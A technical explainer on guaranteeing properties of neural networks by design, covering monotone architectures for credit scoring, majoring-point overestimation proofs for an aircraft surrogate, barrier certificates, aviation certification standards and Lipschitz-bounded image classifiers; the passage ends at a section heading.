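# Proving properties of machine-learning models by design: constraints on architecture and training

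## What it means to prove a property by design

A property of a machine-learning model is provable by design, or a priori, if it follows mathematically from a restriction that engineers impose before training starts. The restriction can apply to the model's architecture, its weights or the rule that adjusts those weights, and the property holds whatever the training data contain. For example, the right architecture can ensure that a model's output never falls when a chosen input rises. Other properties proved this way include limits on how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, and on what the model reveals about any one person in its training data. Engineers look for such guarantees because testing covers only a tiny part of the inputs that a model may receive in use.

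*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) calls a property provable a priori if engineers can transfer it to the learning algorithm as a design constraint. The proof must show that the transfer is valid, meaning that any model that satisfies the constraint has the property, and that the model at hand complies with the constraint. The definition comes from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. Its certification group, which included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, studied what it would take to certify a system with a learned component.

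A valid transfer is a theorem that applies to every model of the same design. Engineers must establish compliance separately for each individual model, including the chip it runs on. Delseny and colleagues warn that a property proved for a model with 64-bit numbers may no longer hold on a platform with 16-bit numbers. Their alternative to proof by design is a posteriori provability, in which engineers train the model first and then analyse it formally.

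Engineers can meet both DEEL requirements and still not get what they wanted. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that it is extremely hard to formally specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. People can instead specify a related property, such as that a small change to the picture leaves the label unchanged. Some properties also need assumptions about the world. A restriction on the model can guarantee that the output never falls as a given input rises, but it cannot guarantee that the output is never below the true value without a premise about the true function. A third requirement is therefore that the formal property is the one the engineers want and that its premises hold.

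### A network small enough to prove by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies an activation function to the results. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. In supervised training, the weights and biases start at largely arbitrary values. A program measures the network's error on labelled examples (the loss), computes which way to move each weight to reduce it (the gradient), moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because nobody picks the final weights, a proof that must hold before training cannot depend on their exact values.

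Take a lender that scores the risk of applicants. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, mentions credit scoring as a field where regulation imposes monotonicity: a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Let $x_1$ be the number of missed payments and $x_2$ the applicant's debt in some unit, and suppose that training has produced this network:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2-4),\quad \text{score}=h_1+2h_2+1.$$

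An applicant with one missed payment and one unit of debt has $h_1=2$, $h_2=0$ and a score of 3. A second missed payment raises $h_1$ to 4, $h_2$ to 1 and the score to 7.

A function is monotone in an input if its output never decreases when that input rises and the other inputs stay fixed. To prove this for missed payments, the argument must cover every pair of applicants with equal debt, one of whom has missed more payments. Each weighted sum in the hidden layer multiplies the number of missed payments by a non-negative weight, so the sum is at least as large for the applicant who has missed more. Adding the same bias to both sums keeps their order, and ReLU never reverses it, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are also at least as large for that applicant. These values are the inputs to the next layer, where the same reasoning applies. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive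 Modeling* (2026), a paper on the mechanics of materials such as heart-valve tissue, gives the argument as an induction over any number of layers, assuming only that the weights are non-negative and that the activation never decreases. The proof uses only the signs of the numbers 2, 1 and 3, so it is available before training.

One negative weight can break the property. Changing the 2 in the output layer to −3 makes the score $h_1-3h_2+1$. The applicant with one missed payment still scores 3, but a second missed payment now lowers the score to 2.

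Negative weights do not always do damage, however. Bollig gives a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The network has several negative weights but is still monotone, so the sign constraint is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and −0.1. The new network returns 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it appears to approximate the maximum. But it is not monotone, because raising the first input from 4 to 8 while keeping the second at 9 lowers the output from 9.026 to 9.006. Few people would notice this by reading the weights, even though there are only nine.

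The constraint also limits which functions a network can represent. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so they cannot represent a curve that rises and then levels off. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks cannot even approximate the maximum, which is convex. When all weights are non-negative, raising $x_2$ can switch hidden neurons on but never off, so the slope in $x_1$ cannot decrease. For the maximum, the slope in $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0 when $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$.

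Researchers have responded with looser constraints that still guarantee monotonicity. Sartor and colleagues use the fact that two order-reversing layers in a row preserve order. They prove that ReLU networks with non-positive weights and at least four layers can approximate any monotone function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces another monotone architecture that can also approximate any monotone function, and uses it to learn barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a controlled system stays out of its unsafe states.

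### Bounding how strongly a network reacts

Another property that yields to the same layer-by-layer method is a limit on sensitivity. Stating it requires a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change in several numbers at once. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the $L_1$ norm adds up the individual changes, and the $L_\infty$ norm takes the largest of them. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ such that

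$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x,x'.$$

A Lipschitz constant means little without a stated norm. In the lender's original network, the score is steepest where both hidden neurons are active, and there it equals $4x_1+7x_2-8$. If neither input changes by more than 1, the score changes by at most 11, so the Lipschitz constant is 11 in the $L_\infty$ norm. In the Euclidean norm it is $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8.1.

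Multiplying bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change gives a bound for the whole network. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the hidden layer amplifies a change by at most $1+3=4$ and the output layer by at most $1+2=3$, so the network amplifies it by at most 12. This is slightly looser than the true maximum of 11, but computing it takes only two additions and one multiplication. A designer who caps each layer's amplification in advance therefore has a proved cap for the network. For an image classifier, such a cap yields a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. Delseny and colleagues also list Gaussian processes, statistical models whose smoothness the designer fixes by choosing a covariance function.

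### Keeping to the constraint during training

A gradient step can make a weight negative, so training needs a way to keep the weights non-negative. One way is reparametrisation, in which the program trains an unconstrained number $v$ and uses $v^2$ as the weight, which can't be negative. Sartor and colleagues name squaring and the absolute value as the usual choices. Another way is a constrained update, in which the program moves any negative weight to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a gradient step takes a weight from 0.1 to −0.2, the program sets it to zero before the next step. With either method, the final weights satisfy the constraint, and anyone can confirm this by reading them.

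A penalty is a weaker method. It adds a term to the loss wherever the network violates the property at a sampled point, and training balances that term against accuracy. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, tested this by training small networks to fit an increasing function to 100 noisy observations. To make the task harder, they used a target with a nearly flat stretch in the middle that fell slightly. They applied the penalty to the slope at 200 points during training, then checked the slope at 10,000 points. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, only 2 of the penalty-trained networks had no violations, while a network that was monotone by architecture had no violations in any run.

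The violations were small, affecting about 0.6% of the evaluation points on average, and would be harmless for many purposes, but they have a systematic cause. The penalty contributes no gradient where the slope is already non-negative, so later training steps can make the slope negative again, and the penalty takes effect only after that happens. In a related experiment, the penalty fell to zero on the training grid while the slope remained negative between grid points.

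Wiedemann and colleagues' own remedy couples the network to a second, jointly trained one that supplies a permissible target slope, and all 100 of its runs were also clean. That result was measured at 10,000 points, while the monotone architecture's equal result follows from a theorem that covers every point. The monotone architecture lost some accuracy in this test, but less than the alternatives did. Its average error on the training data was 0.085, compared with 0.078 for a network trained without any constraint, 0.092 for the penalty and 0.096 for the coupled networks.

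### Checking a trained network instead

Verifying a network after training it without restrictions is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Each ReLU is either off, giving zero, or on, passing its input through. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods settle most questions about it quickly. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations, which for $n = 300$ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

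No algorithm can remove this obstacle in general unless many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are also easy. Wurm's paper of September 2026 shows this for monotonicity. Deciding whether any assignment makes a logical formula in yes/no variables true is a standard hard problem. From such a formula, Wurm builds a ReLU network $g$ with values between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere if no such assignment exists and reaches 1 if one does. The construction then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z)-t)$. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the output is always zero and therefore monotone in $t$. If $g$ takes some positive value $c$, the output at that point falls from $c$ to zero as $t$ rises from 0 to $c$. A fast monotonicity checker that is always correct would therefore also decide whether the formula has a solution.

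Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but in general there is no known short proof that none exists. Wurm credits this result for ReLU to earlier work on rules extracted from networks, adds an explicit construction, and extends the hardness result to other activations. Wurm also concludes that an architecture monotone by construction replaces the hard check with a "syntactic invariant", which in the lender's case means checking the signs of six weights.

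The Lipschitz constant is no easier to compute after training. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer ReLU networks it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. Even when a network has only one input and one output, tracing its graph can be impractical, because the graph of a deep network can have exponentially many straight pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for these one-input, one-output networks, unless P = NP.

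These are worst-case results, and real networks are often easier to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifiers have become much more scalable in recent years. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, reports results for 2,011 monotonicity queries, each about a single image sample over a fixed range. The verifier answered every query within five minutes, proving the property for 56.39% of the samples and finding counterexamples for the other 877 (43.61%). On a harder property concerning blur, 1,251 of 2,011 queries timed out. Checking after training is therefore workable for some properties, but when it finds counterexamples, an engineer still has to repair the network.

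### Designing a network that is cheap to check

*SMLE* (safe machine learning via embedded overapproximation; Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) takes an intermediate approach. An ordinary network of any size computes a list of intermediate values. Two much simpler models use the same input to compute a lower and an upper limit for each value, and a clipping step keeps the value within those limits. A final linear layer then produces the output.

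Clipping makes the property easier to check because the large network's clipped values always lie in the box that the simple models define. The checker can therefore leave out the large network and test only whether any point in the box leads to a forbidden output. This test takes polynomial time if the limits are linear functions and the property consists of linear inequalities. If no point leads to a forbidden output, the property is proved. Any point that does may be a false alarm, since the large network might never produce it. The checker is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one.

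Training alternates gradient steps with repairs. In each repair, the program searches for a counterexample and makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes it, a more elaborate constrained update than resetting a weight to zero. After training, it repeats the repairs until no counterexample remains or it reaches an iteration limit. The architecture guarantees that the check is computationally tractable, but a given model may still fail it. In Francobaldi and Lombardi's experiments, every model passed. Correcting the training labels in advance left violations on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each output at run time gave a full guarantee but slowed predictions by a factor of up to $2^{13}$, about 8,000, while SMLE roughly doubled the time. Francobaldi and Lombardi left the robust treatment of floating-point rounding for later, so compliance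 on a real machine remained partly open.

The original SMLE handles properties of one input at a time, whereas monotonicity compares two. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extended the method to pairs of inputs, and all the models it reports again reached zero violations, but with lower accuracy. In recognising the digit zero when each pixel may shift by up to 0.1, 90.57% of SMiLE's answers were correct and verified, against 99.00% for CROWN-IBP, a training method built specifically for robustness. SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to predict and verify the whole test set, and CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds.

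### Five questions for any proof by design

The same questions apply to any claim that a model has a property by design, and the lender's network is simple enough that we can answer all of them.

- What did the engineers want? A score that never rewards an applicant for a missed payment.
- What did they prove? That the score never falls when missed payments rise and debt stays fixed. If the lender's software also computes the debt figure from the payment record, the two inputs move together. The theorem then covers the wish only because the network is monotone in debt as well.
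- From which constraint? Non-negative weights and an activation that never decreases.
- On which premises? Monotonicity itself needs none about the borrowers. An accurate score does need one: if true risk sometimes falls as debt rises, perhaps because banks lend most to their safest customers, the constraint forces the model to be wrong there.
- What shows that the running system complies? The signs of the six weights in the deployed file, together with an argument that the machine's rounded arithmetic preserves order as exact arithmetic does.

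## An aircraft computation that must never be underestimated

Some decisions on board an aircraft depend on a quantity that requires a heavy simulation to compute. The flight computer may lack the memory or speed to run it, so engineers look for a surrogate, a smaller function that approximates the simulation. The surrogate's errors are often only wasteful in one direction but can be deadly in the other. For example, overestimating a vehicle's braking distance makes it brake early, but underestimating it may cause a crash. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, trained a monotone network as the surrogate for an aircraft simulation and proved that it never underestimates the simulation's output.

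The simulation takes six numbers that describe the flight conditions and returns one number about a complex physical phenomenon that the paper does not identify. In flight, a program triggers an action if that number is below a threshold. If the network's output is below the threshold, the simulation's output must be below it too, so the action is safe. Because the network can overestimate, the program sometimes withholds an action that the simulation's output would have allowed.

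### Majoring points

Let $f$ be the simulation, $g$ the network and $D$ the set of possible inputs. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the notation $x\le x'$ means that each number in $x$ is at most its counterpart in $x'$. The proof requires both functions to be monotone, meaning that $x\le x'$ implies $g(x)\le g(x')$ and $f(x)\le f(x')$. The network's non-negative weights ensure this by design, but for the simulation it is an assumption.

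Gauffriau and colleagues call a finite list of pairs $(a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_m,b_m)$ majoring points for $f$ if the following holds for every non-decreasing function $g$:

$$\text{if } g(a_i)\ge b_i \text{ for all } i=1,\dots,m,\quad\text{then } g(x)\ge f(x)\text{ for all }x\in D.$$

Majoring points reduce a claim about infinitely many inputs to $m$ comparisons. A single pair is enough if $a_1$ is the lowest corner of the domain and $b_1$ is the maximum of $f$. Any non-decreasing function that is at least $b_1$ at that corner is at least $b_1$ everywhere, so it never underestimates $f$. Such a surrogate is useless, however, because it is far too high almost everywhere.

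For a tighter fit, engineers can cover the domain with boxes. A box with lower corner $y$ and upper corner $y'$ contains the inputs $x$ with $y\le x<y'$. For each box, they run the simulation at the upper corner and require the network to reach that value at the lower corner, so $g(y)\ge f(y')$. To prove that this is enough, take any input $x$ in the domain and a box that contains it. Then

$$g(x)\ \ge\ g(y)\ \ge\ f(y')\ \ge\ f(x).$$

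The first inequality holds because $x$ is at or above $y$ and the network is non-decreasing. The second is the requirement for the box. The third holds because $y'$ is at or above $x$ and the simulation is non-decreasing. Every input lies in some box, so the network is at or above the simulation on the whole domain.

### Four boxes for $x^2$

Take $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 up to but not including 1, and cut the interval into four boxes of width 0.25. The following small network has only non-negative weights:

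$$g(x)=0.0625+0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

It meets all four requirements exactly:

| Box | $x^2$ at the upper corner | Network at the lower corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an input such as 0.6, which is not a corner, the proof gives $g(0.6)\ge g(0.5)=0.5625\ge 0.6^2=0.36$. The network's output there is 0.7375, about twice the true value, and its largest overshoot on any input is about 0.45. Narrower boxes reduce the overshoot. With 100 boxes, the required values at the lower corners exceed $x^2$ by at most 0.02.

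The example also shows how the proof depends on the premise about $f$. Suppose the true function had a narrow spike that reached 2 at $x=0.6$. The values at the corners would not change, so the network would pass all four comparisons and still be far too low at 0.6. No finite set of samples that misses the spike can reveal it.

### Finishing the proof after training

Gauffriau and colleagues train the network on the majoring points and set any negative weight to zero after each gradient step. The target in their loss is slightly above each requirement, at $b_i+\beta$, and the loss can penalise falling short of this target more heavily than exceeding it.

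They prove that if the network is large enough and its activation steep enough, the weights that minimise this loss satisfy every requirement. A network that falls below $b_i$ at even one point misses its target there by more than $\beta$, which alone adds more than a fixed amount to the loss. A large enough network can bring the total loss over all points down to that amount or less, so the best weights must meet every requirement.

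This theorem does not guarantee that a real training run will succeed, because gradient descent may stop at weights that are not the best ones, and no formula gives the network size needed. But the overestimation proof does not need the theorem. After training, a program evaluates the network at each $a_i$ and compares the result with $b_i$. If all the comparisons succeed, the chain of inequalities applies, regardless of how the weights were found. If some fail, Gauffriau and colleagues enlarge the network and train again. A cruder fix is to raise the final bias by the largest shortfall. Adding a constant keeps the network monotone, so any monotone network can be made to pass the check this way, though it loses some accuracy.

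The sign constraint therefore guarantees monotonicity before training, and the check establishes the rest of the guarantee afterwards. The check takes little computation, since it needs only one ordinary evaluation of the network per majoring point.

### The industrial test

For the aircraft simulation, Gauffriau and colleagues had 150,000 examples on a fixed grid and another 150,000 at random inputs. Each network had four layers of 64 neurons and 17,088 stored numbers, about a ninth of the number of grid examples. They measured error as the root mean square difference from the simulation and reported how often each network overestimated.

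| Method | Error | Test inputs overestimated | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Plain network trained on outputs raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone network, 150,000 majoring points on the grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone network, 110,000 majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The plain network is about 94 times as accurate as the best guaranteed one, but its estimates are too low on more than a third of the test inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues judged the guaranteed networks' results acceptable for the application.

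Most of the guaranteed network's error comes from the boxes. A grid of 150,000 points in six dimensions has only about seven values per input, so each box is wide and the simulated value rises a lot from its lower corner to its upper corner, by 262.7 on average. Any network that meets the requirements must therefore overshoot by at least that much on average at the lower corners, however well it is trained.

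### What the proof buys

From the table alone, the proof seems to add very little. The plain network raised by 300 also overestimated on every test input, with a slightly smaller error, and it needs neither sign constraints nor majoring points.

The majoring-point proof covers the whole domain, including inputs that nobody tested. The industrial test used 75,000 inputs drawn at random. A clean result on that many supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 25,000 for inputs drawn in the same way. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs of a computationally demanding simulation. Even then, the failure rate could be much higher for an aircraft that spends its time in an unusual part of the domain.

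A constant shift can also fail in practice. Gauffriau and colleagues ran a test on a function of one input with sudden jumps. A plain network with its output raised by 0.5 was too low on 0.5% of 100,000 test inputs and had an error of 0.59. The monotone network with majoring points on a grid, which is the method with the proof, was never too low and was also more accurate, with an error of 0.23.

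In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) argues that a network with a guarantee should be compared only with other models that carry it. According to Tan, researchers on monotone networks usually measure how much accuracy a constrained model loses against an unconstrained one, even in fields such as credit scoring, where existing methods are already monotone.

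By that standard, the aircraft network should be compared with a lookup table. For any input, the table returns the simulation's value at the upper corner of the box containing that input. It never underestimates a monotone simulation, and it is always at least as accurate as a network that meets the same requirements, because the network's output must be at or above the table's value everywhere. In the test with one input, the table's error was 0.10. The network's advantage is that it uses less memory, so it makes sense only where the table does not fit.

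The table and the network both assume that the simulation is monotone, and this assumption is easy to get wrong. The printed formula for the one-input test function violates it. Between −1 and 1 the function is $-\mathrm{sign}(x)\,x^2+\sin x$, which falls from about 0.23 at $x=0.45$ to −0.16 at $x=1$. This is probably a misprint, since removing the minus sign makes the function monotone. The table of results lists a formal guarantee, but the overestimation theorem does not apply to the function as printed. An aircraft simulation is a large program rather than a one-line formula, so engineers need to argue from the physics that it is monotone, and they also need to rule out small reversals caused by its numerical methods.

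### Why the aircraft network does not use ReLU

The small network for $x^2$ used ReLU, but the aircraft network uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, because non-negative weights limit ReLU networks to convex functions. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. ReLU networks with non-negative weights have this limit however many layers they have, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying ReLU keeps it convex.

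*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives $\sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example of a function that such networks can't approximate closely. Suppose a convex network is always within $c$ of $\sqrt{x}$. Its output is then at most $c$ at 0 and at most $1+c$ at 1. Because the network is convex, its output at $x=0.25$ can't be above the line between those two points, which has a height of at most $0.25+c$ there. But $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$, so the output must also be at least $0.5-c$. Both conditions hold only if $c\ge 1/8$, so adding neurons or layers can't reduce the maximum error below $1/8$.

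A network that must never underestimate does even worse. Its output at 0.25 must be at least 0.5, which forces $c\ge 1/4$. The straight line $x+0.25$ is safe and achieves this bound, so hidden layers cannot make a guaranteed ReLU surrogate for $\sqrt{x}$ any more accurate.

Every repair lets the network's output level off. As Mikulincer and Reichman recount, Sill's design from the 1990s takes the largest value within each of several groups of increasing linear functions and then the smallest of those results. Taking the smallest value lets the slope fall. Daniels and Velikova later used the threshold activation, which jumps from 0 to 1, and showed that such networks can approximate every continuous monotone function. Their construction needs as many hidden layers as there are inputs.

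Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough for any number of inputs. Two layers are not enough. Suppose, for example, that a two-layer network must return 0 at $(2,0)$, 0 at $(0,2)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. No two of these points are ordered, so monotonicity permits all three values. But with non-negative weights, any neuron that is on at $(1,1)$ is also on at $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, depending on which of its two weights is larger. The outputs at those two points must add up to at least 1, so they can't both be 0.

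Mikulincer and Reichman also construct a monotone function that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate with a moderate number of neurons, while any threshold network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many. Threshold networks are also hard to train, because the threshold is flat everywhere except at its jump and so gives no gradient. Practitioners instead use smooth versions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but Sartor and colleagues point out that these also have long, nearly flat stretches where training slows down.

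Their own repair, which pairs order-reversing layers, lets ReLU networks level off. For example, the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, which has a negative weight on each side of the activation, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. The two minus signs in effect replace ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0,z)$, which is flat for positive inputs instead of negative ones. Alternating the two versions from layer to layer produces steps, which the four-layer construction can use in place of thresholds.

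Sartor and colleagues also remove the need to choose signs in advance. Their layer splits the weight matrix $W$ into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$W^+\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+W^-\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+b.$$

The first term never decreases as $x$ rises. The second never decreases either, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never increases and the negative weights reverse its direction. The layer is monotone for every $W$, so training doesn't need to constrain the weights. To verify compliance, an inspector therefore reads the code that combines the weights instead of checking the signs in the stored file.

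On five standard datasets, this design was at least as accurate as every other monotone method in the comparison. Its accuracy gain over a simple network with non-negative weights and an S-shaped activation ranged from 0.2 percentage points on criminal reoffending data to 5 points on heart disease data. The design would probably not help the aircraft network much, since that network's error comes mainly from wide boxes.

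### More inputs, many more boxes

Narrowing the boxes requires many more of them when there are several inputs. A grid with ten boxes along each input has a million boxes for six inputs and ten billion for ten. The number grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the width of a box and $d$ is the number of inputs.

Gauffriau and colleagues reduce the number of points by splitting boxes only where it helps. Their program starts with one box around the whole domain and halves it along every input, which produces $2^d$ smaller boxes. It stops splitting a box when the simulation varies little between its corners or when the box reaches a minimum size. In a test with two inputs, a uniform grid of size 0.1 needed 22,500 points. Adaptive splitting needed 14,898 points with a minimum size of 0.5 and 3,315 with a minimum size of 2, though these coarser boxes allow larger errors near the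 jumps. In the worst case, the number of points still grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, and they accept that the number of inputs must stay moderate for most functions.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, from November 2026, applies the same corner argument to systems with thousands of variables. In each system, a function $F$ gives the next state from the current one. The system is monotone if raising any variable in the current state never lowers any variable in the next. Traffic on a freeway can behave this way, because more cars now do not lead to fewer cars later.

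The goal is a barrier certificate, in this case a monotone function $B$ with a limit $\delta$. All starting states must have $B\le\delta$ and all unsafe states $B>\delta$, and no step may cross the limit. If these conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. The third condition covers infinitely many states, but in its simplest form a program can check it at the corners of each box:

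$$\text{if } B(y)\le\delta,\ \text{ then } B(F(y'))\le\delta.$$

To see why this is enough, take any state $x$ in the box with $B(x)\le\delta$. Since $y\le x$ and $B$ is monotone, $B(y)\le\delta$, and the check then gives $B(F(y'))\le\delta$. Since $x\le y'$ and both functions are monotone, $B(F(x))\le B(F(y'))\le\delta$. Training stops when the loss over all the corner conditions reaches zero, at which point the network is a valid certificate. As with majoring points, training is not guaranteed to reach zero loss, but anyone can check whether it has.

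The largest test was an oscillator network based on a model of a power grid, with 13,659 states. The method found a controller and a certificate for it in 787 seconds on average, using 13,666 queries to a simulator. Even halving each state's range would have produced $2^{13{,}659}$ boxes. The paper proves that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of states, provided the initial number of boxes does not also grow.

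A barrier certificate can need so few boxes because it only has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. In the oscillator test, every angle starts at or below $\pi/16$ and becomes unsafe above $\pi/8$, which leaves a wide gap. The aircraft network is a surrogate, so it is useful only if it stays close to the simulation everywhere, which takes small boxes wherever the simulation varies.

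A system with few dimensions can still require many boxes. For a traffic model with two states, four boxes were not enough for a certificate, and the successful run ended with 103,000. Checking many steps at once can reduce the number of boxes. In a traffic network with 1,000 states, the method looked 50,000 steps ahead and needed 151,001 queries.

Certification also depended on the choice of monotone architecture. On two of the benchmarks, neither a plain network with non-negative weights nor a network of Sill's type produced a certificate within 12 hours. The paper's architecture did so in about a minute on one benchmark and about nine minutes on the other.

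The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state whose variables are all at least as high is unsafe too. Upper limits on traffic density or drug concentration have this form. A rule that keeps speed between a minimum and a maximum does not, because raising a speed that is too low can make it safe.

### What certifiers would need to see

Established aviation standards expect engineers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can trace a requirement to individual weights in a trained network, so regulators and industry are writing new rules, still unfinished in late 2026.

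EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. It published this first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026, but had not yet responded to them as of September 2026 (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), will apply these standards to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a new edition of its concept paper on AI, which now covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

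The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems is also late. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it together, so it has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. An August 2025 committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the status page of the European working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

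The majoring-point argument offers certifiers something close to the traceability they are used to. The network meets the requirement never to fall below the simulation because its stored file contains no negative weights and passes 150,000 comparisons. An inspector can repeat both checks without knowing how the training went.

The argument covers only inputs inside the domain, so the aircraft also needs to check its inputs in flight. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes combining inherently safe design with error detection at run time, which includes detecting inputs unlike those the model was built for. For the aircraft network, the program only has to compare six numbers with their permitted ranges, whereas detecting unfamiliar camera images is a research problem in itself.

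The proof must also cover the flight computer's rounded arithmetic. Standard rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so multiplying by a non-negative weight and adding in a fixed sequence both preserve monotonicity exactly. The hyperbolic tangent routine may not, because a fast approximation can dip slightly where the true curve rises. If engineers use a routine that never dips and run the comparisons on the flight computer itself, the chain of inequalities holds for the rounded program without a separate bound on rounding error.

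Engineers must still show that the simulation is monotone over the whole domain and never underestimates the physical quantity for the real aircraft. If it underestimates that quantity by more than the network's margin above the simulation's output, the aircraft can take the unsafe action even though the network satisfies the theorem.

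## Image classifiers with a bounded Lipschitz constant

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and predicts the class with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two research teams independently found that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make a classifier predict the wrong class. For deep image classifiers, the change can be too small for people to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

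*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they stopped the known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks later weakened them. A bounded Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it covers every change up to a certain size, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet.

### The margin certificate

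Let $F$ be the function that computes the scores, and suppose its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most $L$. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $M$ the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the score vector by some $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le L\|\delta\|$.

Another class $j$ can catch up with $y$ only if $\Delta_j-\Delta_y\ge M$. For a given length of $\Delta$, this difference is largest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions and no other score moves. It is then $\sqrt2$ times the length, so

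$$M\ \le\ \Delta_j-\Delta_y\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4 and $L=1$. The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.495$. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers the first and raises the second by 0.35 each. That change has length of about 0.495, and because $L=1$, the change to the image that causes it must be at least as long.

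Researchers often test such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and report results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. The radius in the example is 3.5 times as large. With $L=1$, a margin of 0.2 is enough for 36/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, which the classifier rescales to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in a single value. If the change is spread evenly over all $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values in a CIFAR-10 image, each can change by only $36/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.65$ levels.

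The certificate requires only one ordinary evaluation of the network, because the margin can be computed from its scores. But the margin gives a certificate only if the Lipschitz constant is known. In a comparison by Brau and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 image, a standard network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a bounded constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

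### Why the layers should be orthogonal

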